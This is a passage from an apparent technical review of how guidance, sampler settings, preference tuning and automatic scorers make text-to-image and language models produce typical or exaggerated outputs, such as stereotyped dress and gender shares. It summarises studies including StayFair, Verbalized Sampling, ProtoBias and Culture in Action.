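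The contrast rule can be tested on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2. Kim and colleagues compared the share of women at a low and a high guidance scale for 25 occupations and four prompt wordings, 100 combinations in all. If guidance favoured the majority, occupations with more than 50% women would gain women and those with less would lose them. Under the contrast rule, the dividing line is the share of women that the model draws with no prompt. For example, suppose a model draws 55% women for an occupation and 62% with no prompt. Squaring the shares, as narrowing would, raises the occupation's share of women to 60%, while the contrast rule with w = 2 lowers it to 48%.

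| | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of women at the dividing line | 61% | 63% |
| Dividing line after shifting the empty prompt towards "male" | 52% | 50% |
| Male-majority cases in which guidance added men | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| Female-majority cases in which guidance added women | 70.8% | 39.6% |

The line was well above 50% in both models, and it moved when Kim and colleagues changed only the empty prompt that supplies the unprompted prediction. This is strong evidence for contrast. The line's exact position is less certain, because the same curve-fitting put it at 45% in the toy data, where it was really 50%. The majorities in the table come from American workforce statistics, so guidance on FLUX.2 usually moved female-majority occupations away from the real majority. Guidance thus leads a model that draws too many women without a prompt to draw too many men when prompted.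 Results for race were less regular, and in some occupations a minority gained at the expense of the largest group.

Guidance leaves much of the skew unexplained. Across 33 occupations, changing the guidance scale from 1 to 5 moved the share of women in FLUX.2's images by 15.9 points on average. At each occupation's worst scale, that share was on average 44.3 points from an even split. The average distance at the most favourable scale must therefore be at least 28 points, and that part comes from the data, the text encoder or later tuning. For the older Stable Diffusion models, guidance may account for the few points of amplification that remained after Seshadri and colleagues matched captions to prompts.

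Correcting a model's bias does not remove the effect of guidance. Kim and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned for gender balance at its default guidance scale of 7.5. The share of women in its images still changed by 19.3 percentage points between scales of 2.5 and 12.5. A model can therefore pass an audit at one scale and fail at another. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that checking directly requires a complete generation for every combination of prompt, scale and starting noise, and proposes a way to estimate the results with less computation.

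Gender also differs from dress because men and women are both common in unprompted pictures, while robes are rare, so the ratio for a robe can be much larger. The formula therefore implies a stronger effect for robes, but costumes were not counted at different scales in any of these experiments. Generating "an Egyptian person" from the same starting noise at w = 1 and at the default scale would test this directly, provided the pictures at w = 1 were good enough to label.

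### Other settings of the sampler

Other sampling choices besides guidance also change the shares. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) kept trained models fixed and varied the guidance scale, the number of steps and the amount of noise added during sampling. Their data sets included digits on coloured backgrounds and faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The generated pictures were less skewed than the training data at low guidance scales with few steps, and more skewed at high scales.

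The number of sampling steps mattered even with a deterministic sampler. Roos and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and used between 6 and 250 steps. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and rose with the number of steps. Each figure is based on hundreds or thousands of images, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The share of men kept rising well after an automatic score of image quality had stopped improving. Roos and colleagues suggest that coarse steps make errors early on, which divert some images from the usual path to rarer outcomes.

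Adding fresh noise during sampling increased the skew, but only while the model was settling the feature in question. Roos and colleagues propose that this happens because most paths lead to the typical outcome, so a random jump is more likely to move the sample onto one of those paths than off one.

Roos and colleagues also think that high guidance pulls pictures towards the class average. Their data cannot establish this, because a digit's dominant background is both its most common and its most distinctive, so a pull towards the average would look the same as a pull towards what sets the class apart. The dividing lines above 50% in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 are better evidence, and they favour the second explanation. Roos and colleagues do establish that a trained model has no single level of bias, so a claim that one model is more stereotyped than another means little unless both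 used comparable settings.

### What sampling-time fixes recover and cost

The simplest remedy is to lower the guidance scale. *Breaking the Lock-in* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2026) compares this with three other methods. CADS adds noise to the prompt's representation. SPARKE steers sampling with a variety score that takes the prompt into account. The third method, DAVE, is introduced in the paper itself, which reports that the spatial average of the network's internal features becomes nearly the same for every starting noise within the first few steps. DAVE weakens this average during the first 15–20% of sampling so that differences in the starting noise have more effect.

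The figures below cover 1,000 object categories with ten pictures each. Recall is roughly the share of real images that have a generated counterpart nearby, and precision is the share of generated images that look like real ones.

| Model and method | Vendi score | Recall | Precision | Match with prompt (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, usual settings | 1.71 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.295 |
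| with w = 2 | 2.05 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.286 |
| with CADS | 2.09 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.291 |
| with SPARKE | 1.77 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.302 |
| with DAVE | 2.33 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.290 |
| SANA1.5, usual settings | 1.59 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.292 |
| with w = 2 | 1.80 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.283 |
| with CADS | 2.32 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.262 |
| with SPARKE | 1.67 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.294 |
| with DAVE | 2.20 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.289 |

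Lowering the guidance scale roughly doubles recall on Stable Diffusion 3.5 but somewhat reduces precision and prompt match. CADS gives the most variety on SANA1.5, but it halves precision, so many of the pictures no longer look like real photographs. DAVE keeps most of the quality and adds almost nothing to the running time. The loss of prompt match is hard to interpret for any of these methods. In Alsudais's study, pictures with traditional dress got higher CLIP scores, so a drop in the score could mean that the pictures are worse or merely less stereotyped.

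Another approach is to vary the guidance scale during sampling. Jin, Shi and Gu match the scale to their three stages, starting low, peaking in the middle and ending low. With a nominal scale of 9 and ten evaluations of the network, their measure of variety rose from 1.08 to 1.22, and ImageReward, an automatic score trained on human preferences, rose from 0.22 to 0.93. At a scale of 3, where ordinary guidance does little damage, variety rose only from 1.07 to 1.09 and ImageReward fell slightly. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues instead make the strength of guidance depend on the gap between the two predictions, so that it weakens as the gap closes. On one model, this raised recall from 0.582 to 0.600 and improved picture quality without extra computation.

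Other methods generate several images together and make them differ more from one another. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (Bhat, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) does this by pushing apart the network's internal features during the first fifth of sampling, then passing the altered features through the same layer again to keep the images plausible. It takes a fraction of the time of an earlier method that generates 64 or 128 candidates and keeps the eight most varied. *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* (Kim, Um and Ye, 2025) adjusts only the starting noise, before sampling begins. This also helps fast models that finish in a few steps, which leave little chance to intervene later.

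All of these methods aim to increase variety, but a higher Vendi score can accompany more overshoot. Lowering the guidance scale should also reduce overshoot, because it weakens the push that causes it. A method that spreads the images out without changing the scale may only produce a wider range of exaggerations.

StayFair, the method in *Stay Fair!*, shifts the empty prompt towards one group or the other until the share of women stays about the same at every scale. On FLUX.2, this cut the average change in that share from 15.9 points to 8.4 without changing how well the images matched the prompt. The right shift differs by occupation, and finding it requires a search with many test pictures. A quicker version estimates the shift from ten pictures, but on new prompts for Stable Diffusion 3 it reduced the change only from 9.9 points to 8.6, compared with 7.8 for the full search. StayFair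 stabilizes only the attributes a developer names in advance, so a developer who named only gender would still get the robes.

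## Why human ratings favour the familiar answer

Unlike guidance, which exaggerates features regardless of what people like, preference tuning has effects that depend on people's preferences. If raters favour familiar outputs over equally good unfamiliar ones, tuning will make the generator favour them too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this raters' preference typicality bias and argue that it is a basic cause of reduced variety in language models' outputs.

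### How a slight preference narrows a model

Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward for an answer x to a prompt c has two parts:

r(x) = u(x) + α log p(x|c)

Here u(x) is the answer's true usefulness, and p(x|c) is the probability the base model assigns to it. A base model learns to predict vast amounts of text, so its probabilities roughly measure how typical an answer is. The weight α is the strength of the raters' bias. The full equation also has a noise term, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out.

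Tuning makes the average reward as high as possible, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short derivation of the best compromise. If q(x) is the tuned model's probability for an answer, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

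r(x) − β[log(q(x)/p(x|c)) + 1] + λ = 0

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for q(x) shows that the tuned model multiplies each base probability by exp(r(x)/β) and then rescales. When r(x) contains α log p(x|c), that factor includes p(x|c) raised to the power α/β, so

q(x) ∝ p(x|c)^γ × exp(u(x)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a base model tells one joke about coffee 60% of the time and another, equally funny, 40% of the time. If raters are unbiased, α is 0 and the shares don't change. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and squaring and rescaling the shares gives 69% and 31%. If γ is 5, they become 88% and 12%. A slight bias can therefore have a large effect if the penalty is weak.

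Tuning can also reduce variety when raters have no such bias. If the rarer joke is slightly better, with a reward 0.2 higher, and β is 0.1, its share rises from 40% to 83%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the objective itself, because maximising average reward gives no credit for variety and the penalty only limits how far tuning moves the model. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that rare good outcomes count for more. Evidence that raters prefer typical answers therefore has to come from the ratings, not from a loss of variety after tuning.

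### The evidence from text

Zhang and colleagues cite several findings from psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure (the mere-exposure effect). They also tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better, and to think less before accepting information that fits their expectations.

The main test uses HelpSteer, a set of answers that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in likelihood was one standard deviation above average than when it was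 one below. An analysis of all 28,283 pairs, adjusted for correctness, gave slightly lower estimates of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

This is good evidence that likelihood predicts ratings, but weaker evidence that raters are biased toward typical answers. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may assign clear writing a higher likelihood. If so, raters who reward clarity would produce a positive α even if they had no preference for typical answers.

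The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because Zhang and colleagues measured the average log-likelihood per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For an answer of 200 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of only about 0.003 on the total. If β were 0.1, γ would be about 1.03, whereas using 0.57 directly would give 6.7. The sharpening could be much stronger for answers of a few words, but the HelpSteer analysis does not test that case separately.

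A second analysis compared five base models with four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability 51.6% to 61.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This doesn't isolate a bias towards familiar answers either, because the models may assign higher probability to better answers. In one dataset, GPT-4 supplied the ratings, and the models' probabilities agreed with them more often (57.5% to 60.2%) than with people's ratings of a set of summaries (51.6% to 56.4%). GPT-4 may have learned human preferences in training, but the pattern isn't limited to direct human judgement.

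Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy, verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers along with their probabilities. If a narrowed model always gives its most likely reply, it answers a request for one joke with the most likely joke, but its most likely list of five jokes with probabilities can still resemble the range of jokes the base model would produce. The method made poems, stories and jokes more varied.

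| Average diversity score (higher is more varied) | One answer at a time | A plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

*Verbalized Sampling* reports recovering about two thirds of the base model's diversity, which shows that tuned models keep much of their variety. The recovery doesn't show what caused the narrowing, because asking for several answers at once would discourage repetition whatever the cause. For jokes, asking for a plain list without probabilities produced most of the improvement.

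### Common or recognisable

All of this evidence concerns text, and the theory predicts the opposite of overshoot. At γ = 2, it is equivalent to the narrowing rule from the first section, which cut traditional dress in the invented country from 10% to about 1%. This kind of typicality bias could explain why a tuned model keeps drawing the same ordinary citizen, but not why it draws people in traditional dress.

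If raters rewarded distinctiveness instead of familiarity, their ratings would produce exaggeration. With a bias term of α[log p(x|c) − log p(x)], the same derivation would give the contrast rule with θ = α/β. At α = β, the share of traditional dress would rise to 55%.

The psychology that Zhang and colleagues cite does not show which kind of bias raters have. They also mention the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. In Bordalo and colleagues' model, distinctive traits come to mind most easily, even when they are rare. Familiarity also depends on the rater. Someone in Cairo sees Egyptians in jeans every day, while someone who knows Egypt only from films and travel posters may have seen them more often in robes. A preference for the familiar could therefore lead the first rater to favour ordinary clothes and the second to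 favour costumes.

### What people choose when they see stereotyped pictures

The clearest sign that people reward exaggeration comes from research on image search that predates modern generators. Pacific Standard's *Image Searches Misrepresent Women in the Workplace* describes experiments by Kay's team, presented in 2015, on search results for occupations. Amazon users rated the results as higher in quality when the researchers had manipulated them to exaggerate gender bias. However, the experiments can't separate the two kinds of bias, because an occupation's majority gender is usually distinctive of it too.

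In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) used 100 short prompts to generate pictures with DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core. Each prompt contained a nationality, an occupation or an adjective such as "beautiful". GPT-4o then answered yes-or-no questions about whether the pictures reinforced negative stereotypes, for example through clothing, age or background. The stereotype index is the share of questions answered yes.

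GPT-4o also rewrote the prompts to reduce stereotypes. "A photo of a Bangladeshi person" became a portrait of a confident, smartly dressed person in a modern city. The average index fell from 0.36 to 0.14 for nationalities, from 0.35 to 0.11 for occupations and from 0.37 to 0.18 for adjectives. GPT-4o both wrote the new prompts and judged the results, so it may have been good at satisfying its own criteria. But its labels were right about 88% of the time in a sample that two of the researchers checked.

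Barve and colleagues then interviewed 17 people in the United States. Participants described or sketched what they expected from a prompt before seeing any images, and they did not know until the end that AI had made the images. Many of their expectations were stereotyped. One participant expected a French person to appear among narrow streets and cafés, perhaps with the Eiffel Tower. Another, who was East Asian, expected a Bangladeshi person to have dark skin and facial hair, and was ready to accept traditional clothes and a beard as correct. This participant did not know what Bangladeshis look like and had pictured Indian friends instead.

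Participants often found the stereotyped pictures more recognisable and closer to what they had imagined, but they did not choose them more often. In 153 side-by-side comparisons, they preferred the pictures from the rewritten prompts 72 times and the original pictures 66 times, with no clear preference in the other 15. Some wanted more diversity even though their expectations were narrow. One participant thought the original pictures of a beautiful person matched their idea of beauty, but preferred the more varied set after seeing it.

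The near tie is weak evidence for or against typicality bias. The rewritten prompts changed much more than the stereotypes, often replacing one person with a group or producing a generic scene. Rewriting "a photo of a felon" lowered the index from 0.77 to 0.33, but the new pictures no longer seemed to show a felon, so a participant who chose an original picture may have wanted one that fitted the prompt. A fair test would compare pictures that differ only in the stereotyped feature.

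Developers' instructions to raters matter because the picture people expect can differ from the one they prefer. A rater asked which picture best matches "a French person" may rely more on recognisable cues than one asked to pick a favourite. Developers could therefore end up with different reward models from the same raters and pictures, depending on which instruction they gave.

### Judges from the countries in the pictures

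People who have lived in a country respond differently to pictures of it. In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) had people from Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda judge Gemini's pictures of their own cultures. Members of the research team generated 312 pictures by running 13 prompts three times for each country, then evaluated them alongside 16 outside participants. Everyone wrote down what they expected before the evaluation.

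The evaluators saw stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures, and considered half of those demeaning. Evaluators in five of the eight groups repeatedly complained about clothing. They said the outfits came from their culture but were too patterned or excessive, and did not match what people of that age or region wear now. A Ugandan evaluator called the African print fabric in one picture "overly exaggerated". Pakistani evaluators thought the shalwar kameez, the national dress, looked like a theatrical costume. These complaints are about how exaggerated the features are, as well as how often they appear.

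Some evaluators suggested where the exaggerations came from. The Mexican group pointed to the film *Coco*, which popularised Day of the Dead decorations that people do not use in everyday life. South Korean evaluators thought the pictures looked more like television dramas than the country they knew. In both cases, the pictures could seem familiar to people abroad but wrong to people who live there.

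But insiders do not always object to stereotypes. The Swiss evaluators found stereotypes in every picture but considered none of them demeaning, because the pictures showed an idealised Switzerland that the country promotes to tourists. The Ugandan evaluators considered 60% of their pictures demeaning, partly because the pictures showed rural poverty even when the prompt named the capital. They also feared that the pictures would put tourists off. Irish evaluators laughed at the constant pints of Guinness, though those living abroad reacted more negatively than those in Ireland. Across the groups, people's satisfaction and emotional response were not closely related to whether they saw a stereotype.

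The groups were small, and their members often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, average agreement ranged from −0.06 in the Nigerian group to 0.53 in the Pakistani one. The form also included direct questions about stereotypes, which may have made people look for them, and several evaluators were researchers who already cared about the issue. More importantly, nobody chose between a stereotyped picture and an ordinary one. The study is good evidence that many insiders see Gemini's pictures as stereotyped, but it doesn't show that they would have preferred ordinary ones.

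Studies of how people judge generated pictures of their own group also report dissatisfaction. In *Imagining the Far East* (2025), participants were satisfied with only 43.7% of 675 generated pictures of East Asian women. However, the ideal pictures they supplied for comparison closely followed local beauty standards, so they did not want the average woman either. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024) found that Stable Diffusion users were angry at how it depicted their identities. When users ranked Stable Diffusion's pictures for the prompt "Person", the ones they most often placed in the top two rows were among the least similar to the rest of its output. This is some evidence against a preference for the model's typical output, although all the pictures were fairly similar to one another.

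Ratings from members of the depicted group may change the reward signal without making it accurate. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes scoring models trained for three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States. At each organisation, a designated leader rated generated pictures from 1 to 5 after consulting members about how they wanted to appear. These models matched the community's ratings more closely than standard image metrics did. A community's preferences can differ from both the stereotype and the average. For blind people in Kenya, good representation included students in education and at work, to counter the belief that educating blind people is pointless.

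Barve and colleagues' interviews and the community evaluation suggest that stereotyped pictures look most convincing to people who know little about the group. But the two studies used different generators and questions, so their results may differ for reasons other than who took part. *CulturalFrames* (2025) had three annotators from each country rate prompt match, quality, stereotypes and overall merit separately. Repeating this with the same pictures and annotators from elsewhere would show whether a stereotype lowers the overall score only when the rater knows the country.

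### The missing test on image ratings

Nobody appears to have repeated the HelpSteer test on a large set of image preferences. The closest experiment is in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), where 47 people ranked sets of four faces, believing all four were AI-generated. Two in each set were real photographs, and the analysis compared only those two, so differences in image quality should have mattered little. Participants later rated every face for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

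The 47 participants tended to give higher ranks to faces they found more attractive, even when they were told to judge image quality. Faces they rated as more familiar did not rank significantly higher. This counts against a strong familiarity bias, but a study this small could miss a weak one. How familiar a face seems is also different from how typical a picture is for its prompt. Participants rated the faces after ranking them, so ranking a face highly may have made it seem more attractive.

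The link with attractiveness was stronger when Mannering and colleagues asked for "aesthetic preference" than when they asked for "image fidelity/quality". Public preference datasets also use different instructions. Pick-a-Pic raters are told to click the image they personally prefer, while ImageRewardDB raters are told to rank images by prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness. Any measured typicality bias could therefore depend on the instructions as much as on the raters. Roy and colleagues had people choose between correct pictures and prototypical but wrong ones, but told them not to favour a picture for being prototypical, so the participants' choices can't show what raters do spontaneously.

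A direct test could use existing data. For two pictures that match the same prompt equally well, a researcher could estimate log p(x|c) and log p(x) from the denoising errors of a base image model, using the relation that Kong and colleagues derived, and then fit

log-odds of choosing picture 1 = a × Δlog p(x|c) + b × Δlog p(x)

where Δ is the value for picture 1 minus the value for picture 2. If raters favour what is common for the prompt, a will be positive and b close to zero. If they favour what is distinctive, a will be positive and b will be about −a. The pairs would also have to match in visual detail, because detailed pictures tend to be less probable overall, and a taste for detail would make b negative on its own. Fitting the equation separately for raters from inside and outside the country in the prompt would show whether the two groups reward different things.

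## Why automatic scorers take a typical picture for a faithful one

Developers generate far more pictures than they could pay people to judge, so they rely on automatic scorers, which take a picture and a prompt and return a number. Scorers differ greatly in speed. Roy and colleagues evaluated 900 pairs of pictures in less than two minutes with PickScore, a small reward model, and in about five and a half hours with GPT-5.

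A scorer can give a typical picture a high score for several reasons, and each reason leads to a different picture. For the prompt "an Egyptian person", a scorer that rewards common features would give a higher score to a picture of someone in jeans, one that rewards distinctive features to a picture of someone in a robe, and one that rewards good looks to a picture of a good-looking person in either.

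### From a picture and a prompt to a number

CLIPScore compares CLIP's embedding of the picture, v, with its embedding of the prompt, c. The score is

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. *CLIPScore* (2021) explains that multiplying by 2.5 spreads the scores over a more readable range. It doesn't change which of two pictures scores higher.

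PickScore is a larger version of CLIP, fine-tuned to predict which pictures people prefer. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) describes training it on people's choices between two pictures for the same prompt. If the pictures score s₁ and s₂, the predicted chance that a user prefers the first is exp(s₁)/(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)), and training brings these predictions closer to the real choices. The score therefore reflects both how well a picture matches the prompt and anything else users liked about it.

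VQAScore, from *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), is the probability that a vision-language model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes.

Other scorers break the prompt into parts. *TIFA* (2023) turns it into multiple-choice questions, and the score is the share that a vision model answers correctly from the picture. *DEPICT* (2026) has a model answer yes-or-no questions from the picture and again from the prompt alone, then compares the answers. When working from the prompt alone, the model must answer according to what a correct picture should show, "not just what the prompt literally spells out". This helps with details that the prompt implies, but it could also let in stereotypes if the model answers that every correct picture of an Egyptian should include a robe. Developers can also give a general model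 such as GPT-5 written rules and ask it for a grade.

### Why each recognisable cue can raise the score

CLIP learned from 400 million pictures and captions from the web. For each batch of N pictures, training raises the similarity of the N correct pairs and lowers that of the N² − N wrong ones. The networks therefore learn whatever distinguishes a caption's picture from the other pictures in the batch. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) restates a proof that the best possible similarity is, up to a constant,

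log [p(x, c)/(p(x) p(c))] = log p(x|c) − log p(x)

Siglidis and colleagues estimated this same measure of distinctiveness from denoising errors. A perfectly trained CLIP would give a higher score to the distinctive picture than to the common one.

The proof depends on training the model in both directions: to choose the right caption for a picture and the right picture for a caption. *OODBench* (2026) derives the ratio for a model trained only to choose captions, and finds an extra term that depends on the picture. That term could change which picture scores highest for a given prompt. CLIP is trained in both directions, which removes the extra term.

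Because the score is a logarithm, independent cues add up. Suppose the invented country has three such cues, perhaps traditional dress, a particular hat and a particular style of house. Each appears in 10% of pictures of its people and 1% of all pictures.

| Cues in the picture | Share of pictures of the country's people | Ideal matching score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | −0.3 |
| One | 24.3% | 2.1 |
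| Two | 2.7% | 4.5 |
| All three | 0.1% | 6.9 |

The best-scoring picture fits only one person in a thousand. Each further cue adds another 2.4 to the score, however many the picture already has. Cues that usually occur together would add less. Real CLIP scores also have an upper limit, and *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) cites a proof that, when the data are complex enough, embeddings of a fixed length cannot exactly represent the ideal ratio. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

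A judge that answers yes-or-no questions can also score the typical picture higher without making any factual mistake. Suppose it has accurate figures for how people dress in the invented country and elsewhere, and starts with even odds that the person comes from there. Given a picture with traditional dress, the probability that the person comes from the country is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 91%. Given ordinary clothes, it is 0.90/(0.90 + 0.99), or 48%. Both probabilities are correct, because ordinary clothes are weak evidence of where someone lives. The error is to treat this probability as a measure of how faithful the picture is. Real judges may not calculate like this, but in Alsudais's study GPT-4.1 mini gave higher scores to traditional dress when the prompt named a country.

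A cue raises the score only if the scorer has learned to connect it with the place. *CuRe* (2025) points out that, for scorers like CLIP, the training data must pair an object with its region often enough. An image of an accurate but little-known garment may therefore score lower than an image of a famous one. Many image generators were trained partly on the same web collections as these scorers, so a generator and its scorer can share a stereotype.

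In *Culture in Action*, Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka (2025) report that alignment scores rise with exaggeration, while human judgements of cultural faithfulness do not. They studied more than 19,000 generated pictures of activities such as greetings, meals and dances in 16 countries. They had a language model list stereotypical elements for each country, and used an alignment scorer to measure how strongly each picture matched each element. From each of these scores, they subtracted the average score for real pictures of the activity from a web search. The largest positive difference is the picture's exaggeration score.

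This comparison with real pictures is valuable, though the search results could be stereotyped too. For each prompt, Malakouti and colleagues kept the five of 20 results that CLIPScore rated highest, which may have raised the baseline and hidden some exaggeration. The bigger problem is that an alignment scorer produces both sets of scores being correlated, so a picture with a clear, simple subject might score high for the prompt and for every stereotype on the list. In their leading example, CLIPScore preferred a picture with elephants for "elephant ant man", an Indonesian hand game similar to rock-paper-scissors, but it may have been matching the word "elephant" in the prompt.

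Scorers still agree with people much of the time. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (Chang and Chen, 2026) tested scorers on pairs of pictures from *CulturalFrames*, after removing the roughly 9% of pairs with the smallest differences in human ratings. VQAScore agreed with people on 76.8% of pairs and GPT-4o on 72.5%. The paper's own scorer, which was trained on other pairs from the collection and instructed to penalise "generic visual stereotypes", reached 83.5%. Any bias towards stereotypes therefore doesn't make these scorers useless on cultural pictures. But the pictures in a pair may differ in many obvious ways, such as a missing object, so a scorer could do well on this test and still score the more stereotyped of two otherwise equal pictures higher.

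### Typical pictures that break the prompt

Roy and colleagues designed a benchmark, ProtoBias, that tests whether a scorer rates an unusual picture that fits the prompt above a typical picture that does not. One prompt calls for an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch. The other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but its branch does not match the prompt. The scorer passes only if it gives the cockroach picture the higher score.

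Three language models wrote the descriptions from templates, and two others rejected those that didn't follow the rules. Three image generators then drew the pictures. Two vision-language models checked each picture separately against its own description, and a pair stayed in the benchmark only if both models gave both pictures at least 8 out of 10. This left 45,400 pairs showing animals, objects or people. A trained evaluator who rechecked 900 accepted and rejected pictures disagreed with the automatic check on 14% of them, so the benchmark probably still contains some faulty pairs. Visual quality is unlikely to explain the results, because two automatic quality measures gave the correct and incorrect pictures almost identical average scores.

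The table shows how often each scorer chose the correct picture in 900 pairs that six people also judged. For people, it uses the majority choice.

| Scorer | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| PickScore | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| VQAScore | 51% | 47% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |

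CLIPScore and PickScore did much worse than a coin toss, so something must have made them favor the wrong pictures. VQAScore's results are harder to interpret, because it would also be right about half the time if it failed to detect the branch and had no preference between cats and cockroaches. Roy and colleagues could test this with pairs that show the same cat with the right and wrong number of branches. GPT-5 graded each picture in whole numbers from 1 to 4, and a tie counted as a failure. Some of its failures could therefore be ties, which would not show a preference for the typical picture.

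Even CLIPScore may be favouring something other than typicality. Cats are more common in pictures than cockroaches, but they are no more distinctive of animals, because both are animals. An ideal similarity score would favour cats only if captions called them "animals" more often. So the scorers more likely favour what is common than what is distinctive. But most people also find cats more appealing than cockroaches. The quality measures would not necessarily detect that appeal, and PickScore was trained on people's preferences. Objects are a better test of whether appeal matters, since a chair is not obviously prettier than a bean bag, and both scorers did about as badly on objects as on animals.

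For pictures of people, Roy and colleagues used research on stereotypes to decide what was typical. They paired favourable attributes such as wealth with Americans, Christians and heterosexual people, and unfavourable ones with groups such as Nigerians, Muslims and LGBTQ+ people. The prompt might mention only "an uneducated person" and a book on a desk. The correct picture would then show someone from the first set of groups, and the wrong picture someone from the second. Nobody rated how typical the people looked, and the instructions given to the image generators used clothing and symbols to make identities visible.

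This part of the benchmark separates stereotyped associations from a general bias toward certain people or clothes better than the animal part does. The wrong picture shows a disadvantaged group when the attribute is unfavourable and an advantaged group when it is favourable. If the two kinds of prompt are about equally common, a scorer that always rated one group, or foreign dress, higher would get about half the pairs right. CLIPScore got 28% right, which is better evidence of a stereotyped association than of a general bias.

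The mistakes in ProtoBias are all in side details, such as a branch, a lamp or a book, so it doesn't show that a scorer would accept a cat when the prompt specifies a cockroach. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the six annotators were told to ignore how typical or attractive a picture was. GPT-5 received similar instructions, but CLIPScore can't follow instructions. The human results show that people can usually see the errors when they look for them.

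### Training a scorer to choose the unusual picture

Roy and colleagues also trained their own scorer, ProtoScore, on 12,000 examples from the benchmark. They started with Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, and trained it to score each correct picture above its typical but incorrect partner. It then chose the correct picture in 95% of the test pairs for animals, 91% for people and 98% for objects. Before this training, the model was right only 27% to 38% of the time when asked for grades.

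These results don't prove that ProtoScore checks the details. The correct animal is always the unusual one, so a scorer that had learned to rate cockroaches above cats would get every pair right without checking the branch. The test pairs use new descriptions but draw on the same short lists of animals and objects. Adding pairs in which the typical animal is correct would expose this shortcut.

Tests on other benchmarks suggest ProtoScore learned more than the shortcut. On Winoground, which requires a scorer to match similar captions and pictures, ProtoScore got every match right in 64.2% of cases, compared with 46.0% for VQAScore and 7.8% for CLIPScore. Roy and colleagues don't report the untrained model's result, so the model may have had some of that ability before training. On a set of ordinary pictures with human ratings, ProtoScore agreed with people slightly less often than VQAScore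 did (68.4% against 71.2%).

ProtoScore's agreement with the human majority on ProtoBias is only 0.18 to 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score is low partly because both nearly always choose the correct picture, so they would often agree by chance. For animals, two independent judges with their success rates would agree 87% of the time, and a score of 0.18 corresponds to about 89% agreement. The low score still means that ProtoScore's few errors are seldom on pairs that people also got wrong.

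### Attractive faces

A preference for pretty pictures is easier to trace to human ratings. Mannering and colleagues found that people favoured attractive faces, and used the rankings from that study to simulate a leaderboard like LMArena. On such a leaderboard, people choose between pictures from two models, and their choices determine each model's Elo rating, a score also used in chess.

In one simulation, the generated faces were much more attractive than the real photographs, with average ratings of 67.9 and 34.1 out of 100. The generated faces finished 124 leaderboard points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. In another, the real faces were more attractive, at 63.5 against 53.7, and led by only 12 points, or about 52% of comparisons. The two leads aren't directly comparable, because the gap in attractiveness was much smaller in the second simulation. The more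 attractive generated faces may also have been better pictures, since poor rendering can make a generated face less attractive. The simulations show that a leaderboard could reward attractiveness, but not how much attractiveness affects real leaderboards.

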